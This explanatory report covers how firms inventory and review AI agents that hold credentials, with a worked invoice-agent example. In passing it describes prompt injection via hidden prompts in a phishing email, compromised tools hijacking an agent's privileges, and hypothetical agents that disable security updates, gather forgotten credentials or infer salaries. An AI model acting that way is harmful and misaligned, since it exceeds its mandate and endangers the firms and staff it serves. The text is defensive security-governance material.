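# AI agents and automation tools with system access in enterprise AI inventories

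## What an AI inventory lists, and how agents differ from chat tools

An AI inventory is a list of the AI an organisation uses, kept so that someone can review each item and answer for it. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends an inventory in the playbook for its AI risk management framework. The playbook describes it as an organised database with each AI system or model's documentation, the plan for when something goes wrong, descriptions of the data, links to source code, and the names of people to contact. Such lists existed before chatbots in model risk management, which banks use to keep track of the statistical models they rely on.

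An inventory lets staff look up details about a single system, such as when a model was last refreshed (NIST's example), or count across all systems to find how many models are running and how many users they affect. These counts are accurate only if the inventory is complete. NIST prefers an inventory of every system but accepts one that covers only high-risk systems as a minimum.

NIST asks for a named person or team to maintain the inventory but doesn't specify the department. RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook* suggests the AI governance lead or the chief information security officer, with every department head contributing entries and the inventory refreshed at least once a quarter. This is one consultancy's advice, but a similar division of labour is hard to avoid because central staff rarely know what each department has recently signed up for.

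An AI inventory can list very different tools, such as a writing assistant in a browser tab and software that logs in to the finance system at night and enters payments. They differ in what happens after the model produces its output, which is easiest to see by following the same piece of work through both.

### An invoice and a chat window

At an invented firm of 500 people, an accounts clerk wants to check a supplier's invoice for office chairs against the firm's purchase order. The clerk pastes both documents into a chat-style tool, meaning an AI product that returns text or images to a person and cannot act on other systems. The tool sends the text to a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text, and displays the reply that the invoice bills for 44 chairs but the order was for 40.

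The software does nothing more. The clerk decides what to do about the four chairs, signs in to the finance system with a personal password and enters any changes. The clerk is therefore the only link between the model's output and the firm's records. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes this sort of copying between tabs as slow and liable to leave out context.

### The same invoice and an agent

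Now suppose the firm gives the work to an AI agent: software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in repeated steps, towards a goal. The agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, checks them against purchase orders, enters payments in the finance system and emails suppliers. A tool, in this sense, is a function in ordinary program code that a developer has described to the model by its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. The invented agent has one for each of its four jobs. The chair invoice goes through it like this:

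1. The supplier's email arrives, with an invoice for €4,180. Its arrival starts the agent, and nobody types a request. The agent already has a standing instruction from the firm's staff: pay invoices that match an order, query those that do not.
2. The agent's program opens the email and calls the model. It sends the standing instruction, the text of the invoice and the descriptions of the tools.
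3. The model returns a tool call, a short structured message that names the purchase-order tool and gives the order number as its input. Nothing has happened yet in the purchasing system.
4. The program runs the tool. It connects to the purchasing system, presents a credential and receives the order: 40 chairs at €95, or €3,800 in all.
5. The program sends this result back to the model along with everything that came before, and the model returns its next tool call.

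Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model returns ordinary text instead of a tool call, or until the program reaches a limit on rounds. If the figures had matched, the next call would probably have been to enter the payment. But there are four chairs too many, and nobody at the firm wrote a rule for that, so the model might call a tool to search for a second order, email the supplier for an explanation, or pay for only 40 chairs.

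The loop is much the same whoever builds the agent. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes it in five stages, in which the model supplies only the tool's name and inputs and the developer's application runs the tool. A single response may contain several calls or none. NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar flow diagram and notes that the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent as typically little more than a language model using tools in a loop.

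*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) provides terms for the gap between steps 3 and 4. It treats model output, agent decision and agent action as separate things to govern. A tool call that the program does not run is an output without an action.

Booth and colleagues exclude from their project models that answer from their training data alone. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. That boundary is sensible for a paper about agents, but it leaves a grey area. For example, an assistant that searches the firm's contracts needs permission to read them, even if it changes nothing.

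### Credentials, scopes and accounts

The program needed a credential to get into the purchasing system at step 4. A credential is a secret or proof, such as a password, key or token, that lets software into a system. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity calls a password an "authenticator" and uses "credential" for the record that binds it to an identity. Most people who work with these systems call the password or key itself the credential, and that looser sense is enough for following an agent.

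The purchasing system makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, such as whether a key belongs to the invoice agent. Authorisation determines what the caller may do, such as whether its account may read purchase orders or alter them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, frames authorisation as whether an agent may perform a given action, on behalf of a given party, at a given time. If the agent is working for a particular employee, the system has to authenticate both the agent and the employee who delegated the permission.

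A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it allows. In the finance system, the invoice agent's scope might include entering payments but not changing a supplier's bank details. The system would then refuse that change even if the agent's key were valid. Programs often present an access token instead of a password. IDPro's glossary for identity professionals defines an access token as what lets a client program reach a protected resource under OAuth 2, a widely used standard for giving one piece of software limited access to another.

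A service account is an account that a program uses to log in to a system. Non-human identity is the broader term for any account or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. If the firm's IT staff create a service account for the invoice agent, the finance system will record the agent's payment entries under that account's name rather than the clerk's.

### How a chat product acquires tools

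A model needs code to connect it to each mailbox, database and finance system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, is a common standard for these connections. Its website compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use one shape of plug. A company or software vendor runs an MCP server in front of a system, and AI applications that support the standard can connect to that server.

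South distinguishes between the resources and the tools that an MCP server can offer. Resources are read-only data, such as files, which the application selects to give the model context. Tools are functions the model can call to take actions. The first design of MCP had no authentication. Its developers began to address this after feedback from users, and Booth and colleagues now list OAuth as the protocol's main method for authorising agents.

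When someone adds an MCP server to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, it appears as a connector, and Anthropic says MCP makes it possible to perform actions on behalf of users. So the clerk's chat window can become an agent without changing its name or look. If someone adds a connector that can write to the finance system, the window that used to compare two documents can also enter the payment. South therefore counts chat interfaces that call tools through MCP as agents. The connections that a user or administrator has switched on are a better guide to which kind of software a product is than its name.

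Tools also add text to the model's input, so the supplier's email, its attachment and the purchasing system's answer appear alongside the firm's own instruction. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an AI will read, and the AI then follows them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber security bodies, describes a phishing email whose hidden prompts lead a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

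### Scripted bots and no-code workflows

Software was logging in to company systems to do clerical work well before language models could. One large family of this software is usually called robotic process automation (RPA), and its programs are called bots. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US federal government, began using bots in 2018. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) describes them as rules-based software that simulates what a person does at a computer: copying data, filling in forms and signing in to applications. The office's earlier audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), counted 119 active bots at the agency by December 2022. They ran under "non-person entity" accounts, GSA's term for non-human users.

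A bot of this kind is an automation tool, meaning software that acts on systems by fixed rules, with or without an AI step. *RPA Hub features*, ServiceNow's documentation for its commercial product, defines a bot process as a set sequence of actions. Some of the product's robots run unattended and others need human input. The product stores credentials in groups so that several processes can reuse them. No-code workflows are also automation tools. The person building one arranges blocks on a screen (when an email arrives, save the attachment, then post a message) and gives the workflow access to each system it uses.

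Bots, workflows and agents can therefore hold the same credentials to the same systems. They differ in what determines the next step, as the hypothetical chair invoice shows.

| Software | Access to company systems | What sets the next step | The invoice for 44 chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style tool | None; the clerk pastes text in | The clerk | The clerk reads the reply and decides |
| Scripted bot | Its own account | The script | The totals differ, so the bot moves the invoice to a queue for staff |
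| No-code workflow with an AI step | Connections its builder set up | The route its builder drew | A model extracts the total from the PDF; the workflow compares it and uses the same queue |
| AI agent | Its own account, or a user's | The model, working from the results so far | The agent may look for a second order, write to the supplier or pay for 40 |

People are most likely to misclassify workflows with an AI step, because these contain a language model but are not agents. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow code paths that a developer set in advance, and an agent if the model directs its own steps and tool use. A model in a workflow may even choose the branch, such as sending refund requests one way and technical questions another, but the system is still a workflow because a person defined every branch.

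Usage is not settled, though. Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems", so a vendor's use of that adjective doesn't show which kind a product is. South uses a broader definition of agents that includes some repeated workflow automations, in which a language model turns incoming data into tool calls and database operations. A workable test for borderline cases is whether someone could list, before the software runs, every route it might take.

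Commercial products often combine fixed and model-chosen parts. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes software for Business Central, the company's accounting product, that does much of what the invented agent does. In the fixed part, a background task watches a mailbox and a text-recognition service extracts the figures from each PDF. The software then moves through the accounting screens, choosing buttons and filling in fields as a user would. Microsoft states that these steps "aren't hardcoded" and that AI selects each one from the context. If the accounting system rejects an entry, the agent can process the error message and try a different input. The software is an agent by the test above, even though some of its parts are fixed.

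Microsoft's Payables Agent works within permissions that an administrator assigns, and Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent* describes it as acting as a user with access only to the parts of the product it needs. Microsoft's overview still lists matching against purchase orders as unsupported, but Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added it. The larger difference from the invented agent is that Microsoft's agent stops earlier. It prepares a purchase invoice, which then awaits approval and posting, and any record it creates for a new supplier stays blocked until a person releases it. The invented agent also enters the payment and writes to the supplier.

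## Why agents with system access need separate entries and review

Suppose that in both versions of the invented firm's process, the model misreads the total on the chair invoice as €41,800 instead of €4,180. In the chat version, the wrong figure appears in a reply and enters the finance system only if the clerk types it in. A clerk who knows what 44 office chairs cost would probably not enter it. In the agent version, the agent's program passes the figure to the payment tool, and the finance system accepts it if the agent's scope allows a payment of that size.

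Anthropic (2026), commenting on agent security for NIST, similarly notes that a chatbot manipulated by an attacker gives a bad answer, while a manipulated agent takes a bad action. A person who enters a chatbot's answers into a system won't catch every error. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex, and a busy clerk can copy figures just as automatically. But the clerk has a chance to notice an error, and enters one invoice at a time. An agent that misreads one supplier's layout can repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier before anyone checks the account.

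For a chat-style tool, a reviewer mostly needs to know what staff paste into it and how they use the replies. For an agent, the reviewer also needs to know what the agent can do in each system it can access.

### Permissions matter more than the model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Suppose a firm uses an agent to process 1,000 invoices a month, worth €4,000 on average, and the model misreads 1% of them. An agent that can only leave notes for a clerk would leave ten wrong notes, while one that can enter payments would enter ten wrong payments, on invoices worth about €40,000. Withdrawing the payment permission would prevent all ten wrong payments, whereas switching to a model with half the error rate would still leave five.

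The same product can therefore be harmless in one team and dangerous in another. The purchasing team might let the agent only read orders, while the finance team lets it pay suppliers. Anthropic draws a similar contrast between a coding assistant in a sandbox (an isolated environment where its code can't affect anything else) and an agent that can write to production systems (the live systems a business runs on). An inventory with a single line for the product, its vendor and its model would give the purchasing and finance teams the same entry and, most likely, the same review. It makes more sense to list each deployment separately, with the product, the team using it and the permissions it has there.

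Permissions limit how bad an action can be, but the model, its instructions and the material it reads affect how often bad actions happen. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a user wants to delete one person's emails from the last month but words the request loosely, and the agent deletes every email from that month and every email from that person. The agent had permission to delete all of them, but a more careful model might have asked first.

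### Access that grows and logs that mislead

An agent's approval can become outdated. An administrator can switch on another connector, or the agent's account can inherit extra rights from a role. Even if the agent's permissions stay the same, its tools can change. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can alter it after a customer has approved it, so that a harmless tool starts returning manipulated text. Fisher and Galluzzo add that an agent with tightly limited access may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

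The six agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent, much like the invoice agent. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and can use all the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

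Chat-style tools also change as vendors swap models and add features. But if a tool can't reach any other system, an old approval stays roughly accurate until someone connects the tool to one.

An agent's actions can also appear under someone else's name. Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly share their passwords with agents and run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. If the clerk did either, the finance system could record the €41,800 payment as the clerk's. The firm would then lose non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and logs to tie each action to the agent's own identity. Until a firm's systems can do that, a search of the logs may not reveal that an agent exists, and the inventory may be the only record of it.

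### A test for borderline software

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any piece of software:

1. Does it hold a credential, or borrow one?
2. Can it change anything outside itself?
3. Does it act without a person at each step?

An agent borrows access when, for example, it works inside a user's logged-in browser session or under a user's account on a laptop. Sending a message counts as a change. A person is present "at each step" only if someone approves each action before it takes effect, so an instruction at the start isn't enough.

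A sensible rule is to give software a separate entry if it has a credential and can either make changes or act without step-by-step approval. A credential alone would be too broad, since a great many AI products with a company login can read something. Software that can make changes needs the entry even if a person approves each change, because approval is often a setting that someone can switch off, and it is weaker when people click through it by reflex.

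Software that only reads can also cause trouble when it chooses its own searches. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the HR system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It has permission to read every document it uses.

| Software | Credential? | Can change things? | Acts without a person at each step? | Entry |
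|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, mail connector that only searches | Borrows the user's | No | No, if it searches only on request | Ordinary, noting the connector |
| The same assistant, able to send mail | Borrows the user's | Yes | Depends on its settings | Separate |
| Read-only document search | Its own or the user's | No | No, if it looks up one question at a time | Ordinary, noting what it can read |
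| Copilot that summarises text in its host application | Borrows the host's access | No | No | Ordinary |
| Browser agent in a logged-in session | Borrows the session | Yes | Usually | Separate |
| Scripted bot with no model | Its own | Yes | Yes | Same access review; a place in the AI inventory is optional |

The mail connector is hard to classify because one setting, permission to send, determines whether it needs a separate entry. With that permission, the assistant can send a mistaken reply outside the firm without anyone reading it first. Document search stays in an ordinary entry, but a reviewer should still check whose documents it can read. The six agencies' examples of overly broad permission include a calendar bot that can see all meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

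"Copilot" is a marketing name used both for software that makes changes and for software that doesn't. A ticket summariser inside a project-tracking application, for example, changes nothing. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* reports that NIST's examples of agent systems include an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries. That copilot uses a borrowed credential and makes changes, so it also needs a separate entry under this test.

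A browser agent may have no credentials of its own, so it may not appear on any list of service accounts. But it can do anything the user can do on every site where the user is logged in, and it may be hard for those sites to distinguish the agent from the user. Anthropic considers the open web unusually adversarial for agents, and first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to only about a thousand subscribers.

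The answer to all three questions is yes for the scripted bot, although it contains no AI, which shows that the test measures access. A firm can reasonably leave such a bot out of its AI inventory if another list covers the bot's account and someone reviews its permissions. But including it makes the firm more likely to notice when somebody adds an AI step. Booth and colleagues cover software agents and AI agents in the same project and ask commenters how the two differ.

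Parminder Kocher, a software executive, proposes a different rule in Cybersecurity Magazine's *The Governance Gap Emerging in the Age of AI*. An agent needs its own identity if it meets at least one of four conditions: it persists beyond one session, holds credentials, works across several systems or makes decisions without a human prompt. The rule is about identities rather than inventory entries, but it omits a condition that matters for both, which is whether the software can change anything. An assistant that deletes records in a single application, on request and through the user's own session, could meet none of the four conditions.

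### Where NIST draws the line

NIST has had to decide which software counts as an agent for each of its current agent projects, though none of them is about inventories. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) covers systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots, as well as document-retrieval systems that their developers haven't set up to act autonomously.

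The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, from a month later, has similar exclusions but describes agents slightly more broadly, as software that gathers further context as it goes and "potentially" takes some action. A research agent that runs its own searches and changes nothing seems to fit that description but not the one in the request for information. The dividing test also gives its least certain results for such read-only agents. NIST was limiting the scope of its own work, so excluding a system doesn't mean that NIST considers it harmless.

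The identity project has since received over 600 formal responses to its concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for November. Galluzzo also mentions a planned project to demonstrate how agents can prove who they are and what they may do. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the identity project, has released a summary of the comments. It is still inviting comments, now on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Organisations therefore don't yet have the practice guide that the concept paper names as its final product.

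NIST's work on control overlays comes closest to a separate inventory category. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as least privilege and system monitoring. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or use by adding, removing or modifying controls. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as creating content in response to prompts, and agent systems as making decisions and taking action with limited human supervision. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) puts document retrieval, including retrieval from the web, in the overlay for generative AI.

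Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then continue one use case at a time. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January 2026. It lists no draft for single agents or multi-agent systems. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline's content in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The October 2026 update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

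### The joint guidance and its five classes of risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, offers security teams guidance on agents. It comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks of agentic AI into five classes.

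Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when an attacker takes over its identity. For example, an invoice agent may be able to change suppliers' bank details when it only needs to enter payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent. The organisation might add an outside component without vetting it, or check permissions only when the agent starts, which lets the agent keep using an approval that is no longer valid.

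Behaviour risks concern what the agent does with its access. In the agencies' example, an agent assigned to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data, as when one agent invents a figure and the next accepts it as true. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish what caused an action. If separate agents read an invoice, match it and pay it, an investigator may have to piece together several partial logs to find where an error began.

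A chat-style tool also has behaviour risks, since it can give a wrong or misleading reply, but it has no privileges in the finance system for an attacker to abuse, and no other agent acts on its output. A review form designed for chat tools would probably miss most of the risks the agencies describe. The guidance doesn't estimate how common each kind of failure is, and its scenarios are hypothetical, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a way to rank agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out letting the invoice agent pay suppliers by itself.

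### Objections to a separate category

The same guidance might seem to count against separate entries and review for agents. The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Pillitteri and Vassilev also expect AI controls to be largely similar to those for any software.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises over 80 comments that companies, trade associations and researchers sent in reply to NIST's request for information. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft share, is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. But the commenters also see agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting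 memory and long sequences of actions at machine speed.

These positions are compatible if an organisation gives agents their own entry form and review but keeps everything else together. The invented firm would still have one inventory, one person responsible for it and one security team. NIST's overlays have the same structure, with one catalogue and different selections from it for assistants and agents. The comments are evidence of what their senders recommend, but they don't show that separate entries prevent harm. Wallsten and Oh Lam also note that several senders are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the basis for a standard.

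Another objection is that agents have the same access problems as older software. Cosgrove (2026) argues this in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, and Fisher and Galluzzo largely agree about the causes: shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled security teams for decades. This is a good reason to link the agent's entry to the existing service account record rather than duplicate it. A firm that keeps an accurate list of its service accounts already has much of what a reviewer needs, and a second copy would soon differ from the first.

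But the account record is unlikely to show which model the agent uses, what its instructions are or whose emails it reads, all of which affect what it does with its access. A script with the same account follows the same rules every time, whereas Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to try several routes to a goal, sometimes with tools or data that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic goes further, arguing that existing frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on events "without lawful authority" that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. The agent that worked out salaries had authority to read each document, so reviewing its permissions would have revealed no problem. Anthropic offers this as an illustration and doesn't report how often such failures happen. If they do happen,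 better account management won't be enough to prevent them, and someone also has to review what the agent is for and what it could learn by combining its sources.

Kocher objects more narrowly that assistants embedded in a host application don't need separate entries and review. Kocher's examples include phrasing suggestions in a word processor and a bot that summarises meeting transcripts but can't modify data. The dividing test leads to the same conclusion, so these tools can stay in ordinary entries. But a vendor's update can give a summariser the power to edit, and a separate category handles this only if someone asks the three questions again whenever a product gains a feature or a connector.

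The remaining objection is cost. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, and a company of 500 people may not have a full-time software reviewer. A separate category lets the firm spend its time on the software that can do the most damage, though it doesn't remove the cost. Anthropic similarly wants protections to depend on what an agent can reach and do. The purchasing team's agent, which can only read orders, might get a short review, while the finance team's agent gets a full one before it pays any suppliers.

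## What access agents hold and how they get it

The purchasing team's agent should get a short review only if it can do nothing but read orders. To check that, a reviewer needs to know how the agent gets into the purchasing system. It might use a clerk's permission, its own account, or a key that someone pasted into a settings file. All three let the agent read the same orders, but they differ in what else they allow, how long they last and whose name the purchasing system logs.

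### Six routes into a company's systems

The table gives the usual arrangement for each route. Products vary, and one agent often uses several routes at once.

| Route | Who issues it | What it usually allows | How long it lasts | Name in the logs | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated OAuth token | The login service, after a user or administrator consents | The agreed scopes, up to the user's own access | About an hour, with automatic renewal | The user, sometimes with the application | The user or an administrator |
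| API key | The service that accepts it, at a developer's request | Often everything the service offers to other software | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | The key, or the account that created it | Whoever manages that account |
| Service account | An administrator of the system | Everything in its role | Until someone disables it | The service account | An administrator of the system |
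| Cloud role | A cloud administrator defines it; the platform issues temporary credentials | The actions in the role's policy | Minutes or hours for the credentials; the role itself stays | The role, usually with a session label | A cloud administrator |
| MCP connection | The user or administrator who adds the server | The server's tools, within the limits of the server's own login | Until someone disconnects it or its tokens lapse | The user, the server's account or both | The user, an administrator or the server's operator |
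| Logged-in session | Nobody issues anything new; the agent uses the person's session | Everything the person can do there | Until the person signs out or the session expires | The person | The person or an administrator |

With a delegated OAuth token, an agent acts for a person who has signed in and agreed to a list of scopes. In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches mail, files and calendars in Microsoft 365, the agent's access can't exceed that user's own. An application with the delegated scope Files.Read.All can read only the files that the consenting user can open, so the scope's name is a poor guide to how much an agent can read. The same scope might cover a few folders if a junior clerk consents, and most of the company's financial records if the finance director does.

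The access token expires quickly. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps to a default of one hour and allows no exceptions, because the ministry couldn't cut off a stolen eight-hour token before it expired. But an application can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Microsoft's refresh tokens lapse after 90 days without use, a limit that an agent checking a mailbox every morning won't reach. A single click on a consent screen can therefore give an agent standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it.

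An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service's application programming interface (API), the part of the service that other software can call. Much of its appeal is that it takes only minutes to set up. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo note that a static key doesn't prove who is calling. Anyone with a copy can use it, and people leave copies in configuration files, notes and logs. Some services let a developer restrict a key or give it an expiry date, but these limits apply only if someone sets them.

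A service account at least puts a non-human name in the log. Its role determines what it can access, and no user's permissions limit it. The nearest equivalent in Microsoft 365 is app-only access, in which an application uses its own identity with nobody signed in. Microsoft states that such an application can access any data its permission covers. Under delegated access, permission to read files covered only the clerk's own folders, but under app-only access it can cover every employee's files.

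Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* says delegated access is usually a poor choice for automation and suggests app-only access instead. This is reasonable for agents that run unattended, since an invoice agent with delegated access would stop whenever the clerk was on holiday. But app-only permissions start out broad, so someone then has to narrow them.

Accounts and keys also remain in place after the people who requested them leave. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, reports that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud environments were between five and ten years old, while median employee tenure was 3.9 years. The data come from customers of Entro Security, which sells tools for managing non-human identities and employs Cabra in product marketing.

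Cloud roles avoid part of this problem. A program running on a cloud platform takes on a role, and the platform supplies temporary credentials, so developers don't have to keep a permanent key in a file. The role can still grant far more access than the program needs. Cabra found that 5.5% of machine identities in Amazon's cloud had administrator privileges, often by default. Cabra suspects the share is higher at companies that pay less attention to the problem than Entro's customers do.

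An MCP connection involves two logins. The agent's application logs in to the MCP server, and the server logs in to the system behind it, such as a customer database. South noted in October 2025 that MCP hadn't fully standardised the second login and that developers often built their own. If the server uses one powerful service account for everybody, a junior employee's agent may be able to fetch records that the employee couldn't open directly, and the database's log may show only the server's account.

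Agents that work in a person's logged-in session skip the consent screen. South warns that agents operating a browser or desktop bypass the authorisation controls that companies build into their APIs. An agent running under an employee's account on a laptop can also read any credentials stored in that employee's files. Disabling the account to withdraw the agent's access also locks out the employee. Some applications keep their own sessions even after the account is disabled, and Microsoft advises customers to make sure those applications revoke them.

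### Typical access by type of agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists common kinds of agent, the actions they take and the systems they connect to. The list gives a fair idea of the access each job requires, but it is a guide to legal compliance and doesn't measure the access companies actually grant.

A coding agent writes code, runs tests, commits changes to a shared repository and deploys them to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It therefore connects to the repository, the build pipeline, a terminal and often the company's cloud infrastructure. If it runs on a developer's laptop, it may also be able to access the developer's keys stored there. In *93% of Organizations Use or Plan to Use AI Agents*, Alger (2026) reports that 92% of surveyed organisations had AI on at least some local machines, with the ability to access encryption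 keys and the SSH keys that open remote servers.

Office assistants mostly use delegated access. Booth and colleagues expect them to manage calendars, draft policy documents and recommend decisions, which requires access to several data sources at once. Their permissions can be broader than the product's description suggests. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a connector between AI applications and Outlook, lists permission to read mail for search and to write it for creating drafts. By default, the connector also requests the same access to mailboxes shared with the user, which it needs only if the customer turns on a particular feature. Neither permission requires an administrator's consent, so an employee may be able to approve both without one unless the company has blocked this.

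A customer support agent searches a knowledge base, retrieves order histories and processes refunds, so it needs access to the customer database and the payment system. It usually can't use the customer's permissions, because customers have no accounts in the company's internal systems. The agent therefore likely uses a single identity with access to every customer's records, and its program has to keep one customer's data out of another's conversation.

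Security operations agents read alerts and logs from many connected systems and either recommend a response or carry it out. Booth and colleagues consider this use riskier than office work because security data is so sensitive. An agent that only recommends responses needs no permission to change anything, but an intruder with its read access would still see where the company's weak points are.

In IT administration, agents often have power over other people's access. In Alger's survey, 93% of organisations used or planned to use agents for password resets, VPN access or other sensitive security tasks. An agent that can reset any employee's password can in effect open any employee's account, even if resets are its only listed permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical patching agent with similarly broad access. It can write to any part of the file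 system because an update might need to change any file.

Back-office agents resemble the hypothetical invoice agent. For example, the finance agent that Nannini and colleagues describe also routes invoices for approval, and it may connect to stored documents and a bank's API. Its most important permission is to trigger payments, which a company can withhold and still keep nearly all the time saved on data entry.

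Employees also sign up for personal agents and connect them to work accounts by clicking through a consent screen or giving the agent a password. The employer may have no contract with the vendor, yet the vendor now holds a token for company mail or files. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) cites a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel, where an employee had adopted an AI tool with an overly broad OAuth grant. After attackers compromised the tool's vendor, the token gave them a path into Vercel's internal systems.

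### How many organisations give agents their own identity

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to whoever operates it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or credentials inherited from people.

Both percentages come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners. Otsuka and colleagues make the figure for shared keys sound broader than it is. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that 45.6% rely on shared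 keys for agents to authenticate to one another. A company could do that and still give each agent a separate account in its finance system. The two percentages also come from different questions, so they don't represent separate groups of organisations.

The 21.9% is also hard to interpret because respondents could answer yes whether they gave each agent one named account or issued a new certificate to every running copy. Otsuka and colleagues themselves distinguish the identity of a configured agent from that of a single running copy, and the same agent may run as thousands of copies at once. The survey is reasonable evidence that separate identities were uncommon among its respondents in early 2026, but the question is too ambiguous to support a figure precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

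Shared keys cause problems even when only a few agents use them. If five agents use one key, no one can tell from the log which one made a change. Revoking the key to stop one agent also cuts off the other four, so people are reluctant to do it.

Another widely repeated figure, that non-human identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1, comes from Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025). The report covers the first half of 2025 and gives a ratio of 92 to 1 for a year earlier. Entro analysed over 27 million non-human identities from its own customers. The count includes scripts, build systems and links between applications as well as AI agents, so it doesn't show how many agents a company runs. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* describes the ratio as an average, which a few customers with very many machine accounts could raise. At 144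 to 1, the invented firm of 500 people would have 72,000 non-human identities, which is probably far too many for a company with ordinary office software.

Entro's growth figures are also hard to reconcile. Cabra reports that the number of non-human identities grew by 44% in a year while their ratio to human users grew by 56%. In a fixed group of companies, that would mean the number of human users had fallen by about 8%. A change in Entro's customer base, or in how it calculates averages, seems a likelier explanation than that many users leaving.

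### Effective access

An agent's separate lists of permissions can each look modest while the agent as a whole can do a great deal. Its effective access is the sum of everything it can reach through all its credentials and connected tools, including data that is harmless apart and sensitive together. A reviewer can work it out in four steps:

1. For each credential, establish what it really opens. For a delegated token, this is the overlap between the scope and the user's own rights. For a service account or an app-only permission, it is everything the role or permission covers.
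2. Add what each connected tool can reach with a login of its own, such as the account behind an MCP server.
3. Look for further credentials in the data the agent can already read, such as passwords in emails or keys in configuration files.
4. Consider what the agent could work out, or do, by combining all of this.

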